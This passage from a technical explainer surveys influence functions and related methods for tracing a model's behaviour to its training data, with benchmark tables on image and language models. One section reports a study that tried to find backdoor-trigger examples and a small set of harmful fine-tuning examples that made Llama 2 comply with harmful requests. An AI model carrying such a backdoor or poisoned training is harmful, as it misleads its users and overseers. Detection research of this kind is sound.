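The alternatives so far differ mostly in the training process they assume. Li and colleagues point out that the change to the data matters just as much. The table below shows the exact change in the loss on the 3.2 kg query when each of the five babies is removed, has its weight reduced by 10%, or is replaced by a 3.2 kg baby. The newborn model is fully retrained each time.

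| Baby | Removed | Weight reduced by 10% | Replaced by a 3.2 kg baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 kg | +0.20 | +0.013 | +0.07 |
| 3.2 kg | +0.09 | +0.007 | 0.00 |
| 3.4 kg | +0.04 | +0.003 | −0.03 |
| 3.6 kg | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.06 |
| 5.0 kg | −0.16 | −0.022 | −0.16 |

The 2.8 kg baby has the largest effect when removed, but the 5 kg baby has the largest effect when down-weighted or replaced. The 3.2 kg baby ranks third and the 3.6 kg baby ranks last for both removal and down-weighting, and they swap places for replacement. None of these rankings contains any estimation error.

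The order from most helpful to most harmful is the same in all three columns, but it can differ between columns when leverage varies. Suppose two examples in a linear regression have estimated effects of 1.0 and 0.8 on a prediction, and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5. Slightly reducing an example's weight changes the prediction more for the first example, but removing the example changes it by 1.1 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

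Removing, reweighting and replacing training examples correspond to different practical decisions. When a hospital withdraws its records, they have to be removed. A developer who adjusts the mixture of sources in a training set is changing weights, and someone who corrects a label is replacing one example with another. An influence function directly estimates the effect of a small change in weight, so it is best suited to decisions about the mixture.

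Li and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in their clothing-image classifier. They compared rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Removing an image produced almost the same ranking as giving it a tiny amount of extra weight, with a tau of 0.98. When they made the extra weight 10,000 times as large, tau fell to 0.77, and the overlap between the top 5% of each ranking fell from 94% to 59%.

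Changing the training process had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues compared the result of a single training step on an image with the inverse-Hessian estimate of what fully re-optimising the model would do. Tau was 0.04, so the two rankings were almost unrelated overall, although their top 5% shared 38% of their images. This is a reason to expect influence functions to disagree with methods that use only gradients, even when both are accurate.

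The same comparison of removal and extra weight in a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a tau close to zero. This may be weak evidence about the two changes themselves, because the effects had the expected signs for only 5% to 11% of the images, far below chance. A likely explanation is that the extra training after each change moved the query's loss in the same direction whether an image had been removed or given more weight.

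The choice of behaviour to measure also affected a search for mislabelled images. Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set, then tried to find those images by estimating which ones harmed the model's predictions on a small set with trusted labels. One method, TracIn, multiplies the training image's gradient by the trusted images' gradient at several points in training and adds up the products, without using an inverse Hessian. When the researchers measured harm by the raw score for the correct class instead of by the loss, the share of mislabelled images in the tenth of images that TracIn ranked most harmful rose from 54% to 83%. For an influence function, the same switch lowered the share from 65% to 49%. Retraining without TracIn's top tenth improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the raw score and by 1.1 points when it used the loss.

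## Which extra approximations do large models require?

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes, and inverting the matrix directly would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations. An influence function also needs a separate four-gigabyte gradient for every training example, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in each batch. Methods for large models therefore simplify the curvature, compress the gradients, or skip part of the model or the training data. These shortcuts add to the errors that influence functions already have.

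### Solving for one query at a time

Computing an influence function requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient v, not the inverse itself. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. Iterative solvers use many such multiplications to find the vector that gives v when multiplied by the damped Hessian.

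The conjugate gradient method solves this by finding the bottom of a bowl-shaped function, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. The matrix must be positive definite, so that the function curves upwards in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that the standard form of the method also needs the whole training set at every step.

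LiSSA, another solver, uses only a small random batch at each step. It starts with r₀ = v and repeats

$$r_i = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde H + \lambda I)\right) r_{i-1}$$

where H̃ is the curvature of the batch, λ is the damping and α is a number small enough to stop r from growing without limit. As the steps continue, αr approaches the damped inverse Hessian times v. In the newborn model, with α at 0.1, no damping and a query gradient of 0.8, αr goes from 0.08 to 0.144 to 0.195 and eventually reaches 0.4, which is 0.8 divided by the curvature of 2.

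Convergence is slower in flat directions. With α at 0.1 and damping of 0.01, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 takes about 2,300 steps to get 90% of the way. Stopping early discards some of the movement in flat directions, much as extra damping would. The random batches also add noise. Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps to become accurate. The method also has to start again for every query.

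### Simplifying the curvature

Another approach is to replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that software can invert once and reuse for all queries. A network with two weights shows what this discards. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so it predicts ab when the input is 1. Suppose both weights are 1, the target is 4 and the loss is the squared error. The Hessian and two common simplifications of it are

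$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ -4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Hessian}} \qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Gauss-Newton}} \qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{one block per layer}}$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights and keeps only the loss's curvature with respect to the output. Unlike the Hessian in the example, which has negative curvature in one direction, it has no negative curvature for the usual losses, so any amount of damping makes it invertible. The discarded part depends on how wrong the predictions are and disappears if the model fits every training example perfectly. In the example it is large because the prediction is 1 and the target is 4.

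The block version also leaves out interactions between layers, so software can invert each layer's matrix separately. In the example, raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount hardly changes the prediction, and the Gauss-Newton matrix has no curvature in that direction. The block version has a curvature of 2 there, so it underestimates how far the weights can move when one layer compensates for another.

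Even a single layer's block is too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) gets around this by using the structure of the gradient. For one input vector x, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product gxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC approximates the block as

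$$\mathbb{E}\left[xx^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[xx^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the data and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two small matrices on the right have only 33.6 million entries between them.

K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent. Suppose a weight's input x and output gradient g are both 1 for half of the examples and both 0 for the rest. The weight's curvature is the average of x²g², which is 0.5, but K-FAC multiplies the average of x² by the average of g² and gets 0.25. If g were instead 1 exactly when x was 0, the curvature would be 0 and K-FAC would still give 0.25.

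EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them:

1. Run the model on a sample of the training data, and average xxᵀ and ggᵀ for every layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the two averages, Q_x and Q_g. Together they define a new set of directions for the layer's weights.
3. Go through the sample again, rotate each example's gradient into these directions by calculating Q_gᵀ(gxᵀ)Q_x, and average the square of each entry. These averages are the curvatures.
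4. Rotate the query's gradient in the same way, divide each entry by its curvature plus the damping, and rotate the result back.
5. Compute the gradient of each training example, take its dot product with the result of step 4, and add up the products over all layers.

EK-FAC still ignores interactions between the new directions. For the layer above, it stores about 50 million numbers, three times the number of weights. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, whereas inverting the full block would take more than 10²¹. On a large corpus, step 5 usually takes the most computation because it requires a forward and a backward pass for every training example, though many queries can share these passes.

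### Do closer estimates of the curvature give better scores?

A more accurate Hessian approximation might not improve the predictions of influence functions, since they have other errors that might matter more. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they chose 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted results and the actual results averaged over those 50 networks.

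More accurate curvature gave more accurate predictions. The full Hessian performed best or about as well as Gauss-Newton, followed by the block version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in correlation from the full Hessian to K-FAC in a network with eight hidden layers.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
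|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to one block per layer | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss-Newton approximation harms influence scores most early in training, when the predictions are still poor and the part of the curvature it discards is large. The size of an error in the curvature matrix is a poor guide to its effect on the scores. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton step accounted for 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the lost correlation, while K-FAC's independence assumption accounted for 60% of the curvature error and 18% of the lost correlation.

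The differences between methods also shrank as training neared convergence, so 47% after 1,000 epochs is a large share of a smaller drop. Hong and colleagues tested no transformers and used no damping, which users of large models nearly always apply. The evidence from language models is less clear. Sindlinger and colleagues chose K-FAC for their GPT-2-style models because the eigenvalue correction required another pass over the data and didn't clearly improve the scores.

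The most drastic simplification is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product of two gradients. This gradient similarity needs no preparation, but it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, which is why it missed the harmful sevens in Koh and Liang's digit classifier.

### Compressing the gradients

Approximating the curvature does not reduce the space needed to store gradients. Saving the training gradients would avoid recomputing them for later queries, but a million gradients from a billion-parameter model would take up 4,000 terabytes.

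Random projection compresses gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix with k rows, which leaves k numbers per gradient. Dot products between the compressed gradients are close to the original ones. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.016 when k is 4,096. That is accurate enough to recognise a training example whose gradient closely matches the query's, but the error can scramble the order of the many examples whose similarity to the query is close to zero.

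TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, shrinks the flattened gradient by multiplying it by one random matrix. For a layer with 16.8 million weights, projecting the gradient to 4,096 numbers would require a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra and TrackStar instead project the layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Shrinking each from 4,096 numbers to 64 also leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices have only about half a million entries in total.

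TrackStar combines this compression with a rough curvature correction:

1. Compute the gradient of each training example and divide every entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser Adam already tracks during training.
2. Compress each layer's gradient with two small random matrices, one on each side.
3. For each layer, average the products of the compressed gradients with themselves, and mix in the same average for the queries. The result stands in for the Hessian.
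4. Multiply every compressed gradient by the inverse square root of this matrix, scale it to a length of 1, and store it.
5. Treat the query's gradient in the same way and take its dot product with each stored vector.

If each layer's gradient is compressed to 64 × 64 numbers, a model with half a billion parameters and 168 linear layers has about 690,000 numbers per example, 700 times fewer than the full gradient. At two bytes per number, five million examples would take about 7 terabytes. Scaling each gradient to a length of 1 stops a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every list of influential examples, but it discards the gradient's size, so the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

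### Leaving out layers and examples

Many methods calculate gradients for only some of the parameters. Some leave out the layers that convert words to numbers and back. Others use only LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. Using only the adapters loses nothing if training changed only them, but pretraining changed all the weights, so scores for pretraining examples miss any effect that doesn't show up in the adapters' gradients.

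Scoring only some of the training examples saves even more computation. The FastIF method finds the training examples nearest to the query and calculates influence only for those. This can miss influential examples that don't resemble the query, such as the dog photos that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish. Sindlinger and colleagues instead scored a sample of five million sentences from their corpus. Sampling avoids favouring examples that resemble the query, but a sample of a tenth of a corpus, for example, will miss about nine in ten of the most influential examples.

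A small model can also learn to approximate the scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a 68-million-parameter text encoder to reproduce the rankings given by a 4-billion-parameter language model's adapter gradients. The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra did on the same language model. But it approximates gradient similarity, with no curvature correction, and its performance drops sharply on kinds of text missing from its training data.

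### Following the training run

All these shortcuts start from the finished model, so they give two copies of the same text the same score even if training used one on the first day and the other on the last. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, and later training has far more time to overwrite the effect of an early example than that of a late one. Several methods therefore follow the training run.

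The simplest is TracIn, whose sum of gradient products weights each checkpoint by the learning rate η:

$$\text{TracIn score of } z = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(\text{query}, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Each term estimates how much one training step on z lowers the query's loss immediately. TracIn ignores what later steps do to that effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use a fuller formula for an example that training used at step s of a run with T steps:

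$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(\text{query}, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

The product in brackets applies the gap equation from the previous section to every later step, with H_t as the Hessian of that step's batch. With a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8, so 11% of it remains after ten steps. The target is the change in the query's loss if that one step had skipped the example and the rest of the run had used the same batches in the same order, which is slightly different from ordinary leave-one-out retraining.

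Wang and colleagues calculate the part of the formula that doesn't involve the query by working backwards from the last step. Their calculation shows that an example loses influence when similar examples follow it, because the later examples teach the model much the same thing. In a 410-million-parameter language model, the estimated influence was high very briefly at the start, low for most of training, and then rose again towards the end. The method needs a gradient for every example at the step that used it, and these take up so much storage that Wang and colleagues have to compress them too.

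SOURCE reduces computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within each segment. It therefore needs only a handful of checkpoints, but it doesn't account for changes within a segment.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these approximations by carrying out unrolled differentiation exactly, over the whole training run:

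1. Train the model with a fixed starting point and data order, saving some of the intermediate states.
2. Calculate how the query's loss depends on the final parameters.
3. Go back one training step, reloading or recomputing the state at that point. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query's loss through this step, and how the loss depends on the state before it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

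The method needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Its only remaining approximation is to extrapolate linearly from the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight to the effect of removing the example completely.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting point and data order. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned with adapters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, unlike the earlier methods. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a linear estimate.

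The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because they aim to predict the average result over many random seeds and this test fixes the seed. Still, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Bergson*, using their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. The average rank correlation over 50 queries was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. MAGIC's near-perfect correlation suggests that when the random seed is fixed and the removals are small, most of the error in the other methods comes from their shortcuts rather than from the straight-line step.

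The main drawback of MAGIC is that every query needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on a single processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the other two take roughly the same time for many queries as for one. A thousand queries with MAGIC would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Training Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so a single query about its pretraining would cost $8 million to $14 million.

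MAGIC also requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard recipes don't provide. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then exclude the data from those steps. The method also requires the training run itself, so for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the finished weights, outsiders can apply it only to their own fine-tuning.

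### Errors that build up along the run

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes three sources of error in methods that follow the training run but need less compute: a formula that doesn't match how the model was trained, the straight-line approximation, and numerical effects such as rounding. The numerical effects were small.

The largest mismatch was in the optimiser. The formula used by Wang and colleagues assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is proportional to the current gradient. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, which also uses past gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the results of retraining with an example left out of a single step. The table shows some of the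 rank correlations.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network on MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the correlations were still low at the higher learning rates. Larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation is accurate, and the errors add up over the rest of the run. In the MNIST networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps of training remained. Pretraining usually involves much longer runs and higher learning rates than the Llama tests did, so the errors there are probably larger.

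Estimating each example's effect over only a short stretch of training can therefore improve data selection. When Deng and colleagues selected data this way for a small MNIST network, the best length was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. They also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89, though only in small image networks.

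MAGIC has no optimiser mismatch, because it differentiates through the steps that the optimiser actually took.

### What software makes feasible in 2026

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy and speed of several methods on one high-end processor. The researchers trained each model for only 16 steps on 512 short texts, then repeated the training 50 times, removing a different text each time. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the measured effects and the time it took to score all 64 queries.

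| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 min | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW formula, full gradients | 0.85, 19 min | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW formula, compressed | 0.76, 28 s | 0.64, 103 s | 0.63, 170 s |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 min | 0.28, 7.8 h | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 7 min | 0.40, 57 min |
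| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 289 s | 0.37, 368 s |

These correlations can't be compared with those of Quirke and colleagues, who removed whole subsets from a different training run. In this test, compression made little difference to EK-FAC on the two smaller models. On the largest, it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30 but made the calculation 27 times as fast. Following the training run with the right optimiser worked better than EK-FAC even with compressed gradients, although a 16-step run gives errors little time to build up.

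Sufficiently simple methods can now run on much larger models. Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library can calculate gradient similarity for a model with 72 billion parameters, and EK-FAC for one with 14 billion, on one machine with eight A100 processors. They also ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only adapters, using 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words) mostly about biology and security. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

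The dattri-LLM library can run gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors. Liu and colleagues found it 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competing library. Part of its speed advantage over the Bergson library in K-FAC and EK-FAC comes from compressing each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers, while Bergson used full-size curvature matrices.

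Processing a whole pretraining corpus is still slow at that size. With EK-FAC, the 110-billion-parameter model processed 5.6 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, a million sequences would take two days, and a corpus of a trillion tokens would take 11 years, or about four days with a thousand times as many processors. Liu and colleagues measured only speed and memory on models of this size, and their largest accuracy test used the 7-billion-parameter model.

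## Do the scores find the responsible text in language models?

Influence functions find text related to a language model's behaviour far more often than chance, and removing large amounts of the text they select can weaken that behaviour. They are less reliable at finding the sentences that state a particular fact, and simpler methods often do better in fine-tuned models. How well they perform also depends on whether the test is for text that resembles the answer or text that caused it.

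### A test with a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which the responsible text is largely known in advance:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and filter out the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since these answers presumably depend on the missing sentences.
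3. For each of these questions, score sentences from the full corpus and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

Each grammar question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model is right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The main ranking orders training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two test sentences, which cancels out much of what the test sentences have in common.

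The test covered four grammatical phenomena. Two were reflexives, such as "himself", and negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which usually need a negative or a question. The other two were quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars") and wh-islands, which restrict how questions can be formed ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"). The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text.

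Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods with BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table shows the average share of the top ten sentences that contained the property.

| Phenomenon | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% | below K-FAC |
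| Negative polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% | below K-FAC |
| Wh-islands | 37% | 15% | 50% | similar to K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, but that test was very easy for a keyword search. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, and the filter found the relevant training sentences by looking for those same words.

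The questions about facts came from a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. The best influence method, TrackStar, reached 35% on the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 26% on a 4.8-billion-token corpus of Wikipedia text. This is still far above chance, because sentences that mention both entities are a tiny share of the roughly five million that each method scored.

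Most of the other top sentences for facts had some connection to the question. In K-FAC's top tens for the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention a lot of weight in a very short text.

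The amount of training data made little difference for three of the grammatical phenomena. For reflexives, however, K-FAC found the relevant sentences much more often in models trained on less text, even though those models had hardly learned the rule. At 68 million tokens, the model trained without reflexives scored 62% on the reflexive questions and the model trained with them scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. At 5.6 billion tokens, leaving out the reflexives cut accuracy from 75% to 50%. K-FAC was better at finding the sentences when they had less effect, so a high share of matching sentences is weak evidence that those sentences caused the answer.

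The results for facts have a similar problem. Filtering the Wikipedia corpus lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the text. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse was true for 158 facts. Some of the 261 correct answers probably depended on something other than the missing sentences, such as the order of the training data, which differed between the two models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair of models for each setting, so they couldn't measure this variation.

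The main ranking also requires knowing which of two answers is correct, but someone investigating a real model often has only its output. Ranking sentences only by their influence on the correct answer worked about as well for facts, wh-islands and quantifiers, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Earlier claims about large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier work were image models with 300 million. They showed that EK-FAC estimates were competitive with those of much slower iterative solvers. This supports the calculation, but it doesn't establish that the top-scoring text was responsible for the output. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the evidence on that point came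 from reading the top-scoring text, and this reading suggested that surface features mattered more than meaning.

In two studies of factual knowledge, keyword search found relevant training text better than influence methods did. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, then tried to find the training examples it had learned them from. BM25, a keyword search method, beat both TracIn and a search based on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), who introduced TrackStar, found that BM25 was also better than their own method at retrieving pretraining text that states a fact.

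TrackStar beat BM25 on facts in the newer experiment, but that doesn't overturn the earlier result. The experiment ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct and an incorrect answer. If those answers are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels out "Paris", so BM25 scores a sentence that mentions only France about as highly as one that mentions both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

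Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Text supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also argue that models' reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, or text in the pretraining data that shows how to do something. If a model has learned a method for solving equations, a worked solution to a different equation could matter more than a page containing the answer.

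### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Finding text that states a fact is different from finding text that caused the model's answer. If a thousand training sentences state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one of them would probably not change the model's answer.

Text can also affect an answer without stating it. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the full model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, while a model trained without sentences about Warsaw correctly chose Prague. They attribute this to Warsaw no longer competing as an answer. The sentences about Warsaw had therefore harmed an answer about a different country, but they would count as irrelevant in a test based on whether text states the fact.

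BM25 doesn't use the model, so it gives the same scores whether or not the model learned anything from the text. This doesn't matter when the goal is to find a page that supports a claim. BM25 can therefore do better than an influence function at that task and still be worse at predicting how the model would behave if it had been trained without the text.

Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found that removing every sentence that links two entities only partly prevents a model from learning the fact that connects them. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts even when the researchers could not match any sentence to both entities. They suggest that a model may favour common answers or generalise from related facts.

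Duplicates make the two tests disagree even more. Sindlinger and colleagues note, citing *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), that credit is hard to assign among duplicates and that leave-one-out retraining misses group effects. They found many near-verbatim repetitions in their own corpus, such as standard phrases in patent claims, and removed repeated sentences before training. Their training data was therefore cleaner than a typical web corpus, where group effects would be stronger. They also used the standard formula, without the corrections for interactions that Heo and colleagues proposed in 2026.

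### A negative result from fine-tuning

The best-known negative result concerns fine-tuning, where datasets are small and the responsible examples are easier to label. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training small adapters. They then used influence functions to try to identify harmful examples, examples of the same class as the query, and examples containing the query's backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave.

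The study tested two approximations of the influence function, DataInf and LiSSA, and a version with no Hessian. The baseline was RepSim, which measures how similar two texts are in the model's internal activations. The table shows how often the top-scoring example was of the right kind for Llama 2.

| Task | Three gradient methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 98% |
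| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0–7% | 98% |
| Emotion of a sentence, 5 classes | 27–33% | 89% |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 98–99% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

The failure on harmful examples is the hardest to explain away. Choosing at random would have been right 8% of the time in the second row. The harmful examples also clearly mattered as a group. After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, the model complied with under 1% of harmful requests, and adding 20 harmful examples raised this to 90%.

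The class results are less clear, because an example labelled "joy" might help the model recognise anger, perhaps by teaching it the format of the task. An influence function could then be right to give that example a high score. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, RepSim's selections produced better models. For arithmetic, every method's selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

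Li and colleagues (2024) propose three causes, the first of which is damping. If most directions have almost no curvature, the damped inverse Hessian is close to 1/λ in nearly all of them, so it only rescales the gradient by a constant. This would explain why LiSSA's results were almost the same as those of the method with no Hessian, although the paper demonstrated the effect with simulated matrices instead of a real model's curvature.

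Uncertain convergence is the second. The accuracy of the gradient methods rose and fell during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third proposed cause is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because their scores depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

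### Removing indirect evidence and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the selected text, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) to find out how models learn a rule from sentences that don't contain an example of it.

They trained five small language models, with about 67 million parameters each, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Accuracy on pairs of sentences has no usable derivative, so they used EK-FAC to estimate each training sentence's influence on a smooth loss:

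$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{incorrect})$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss gives each pair's margin a weight of σ(−m). A pair on which the model favors neither option (m = 0) has a weight of 0.5, and a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin (m = 5) has a weight of 0.007. The scores therefore concentrate on pairs where the model's preference is weak.

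Dai and colleagues filtered out the sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

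The damage was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. This second effect was somewhat larger between related phenomena, such as different kinds of agreement. The selected sentences often had part of the relevant structure. In the median case, they met the filters' structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random group did.

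For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences of *direct* evidence, and this did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But they chose the direct sentences at random instead of by influence, and often left many others in the corpus, so the comparison does not show that indirect evidence is more important in general.

Some of the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses for reflexives, such as "the boy hurt his knee", may have helped the model learn the rule, which changes how to read the 30% in the earlier table. One of the 15 phenomena uses the same set of reflexive questions, and removing its indirect evidence also reduced accuracy.

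The experiment is among the strongest evidence that influence functions find text that matters to a language model. However, it only supports using them to select large groups of text, and the models were tiny by current standards. It didn't test whether the top-scoring sentence had more effect than the thousandth, or whether the size of any score was right.

### When removing the top examples changes little

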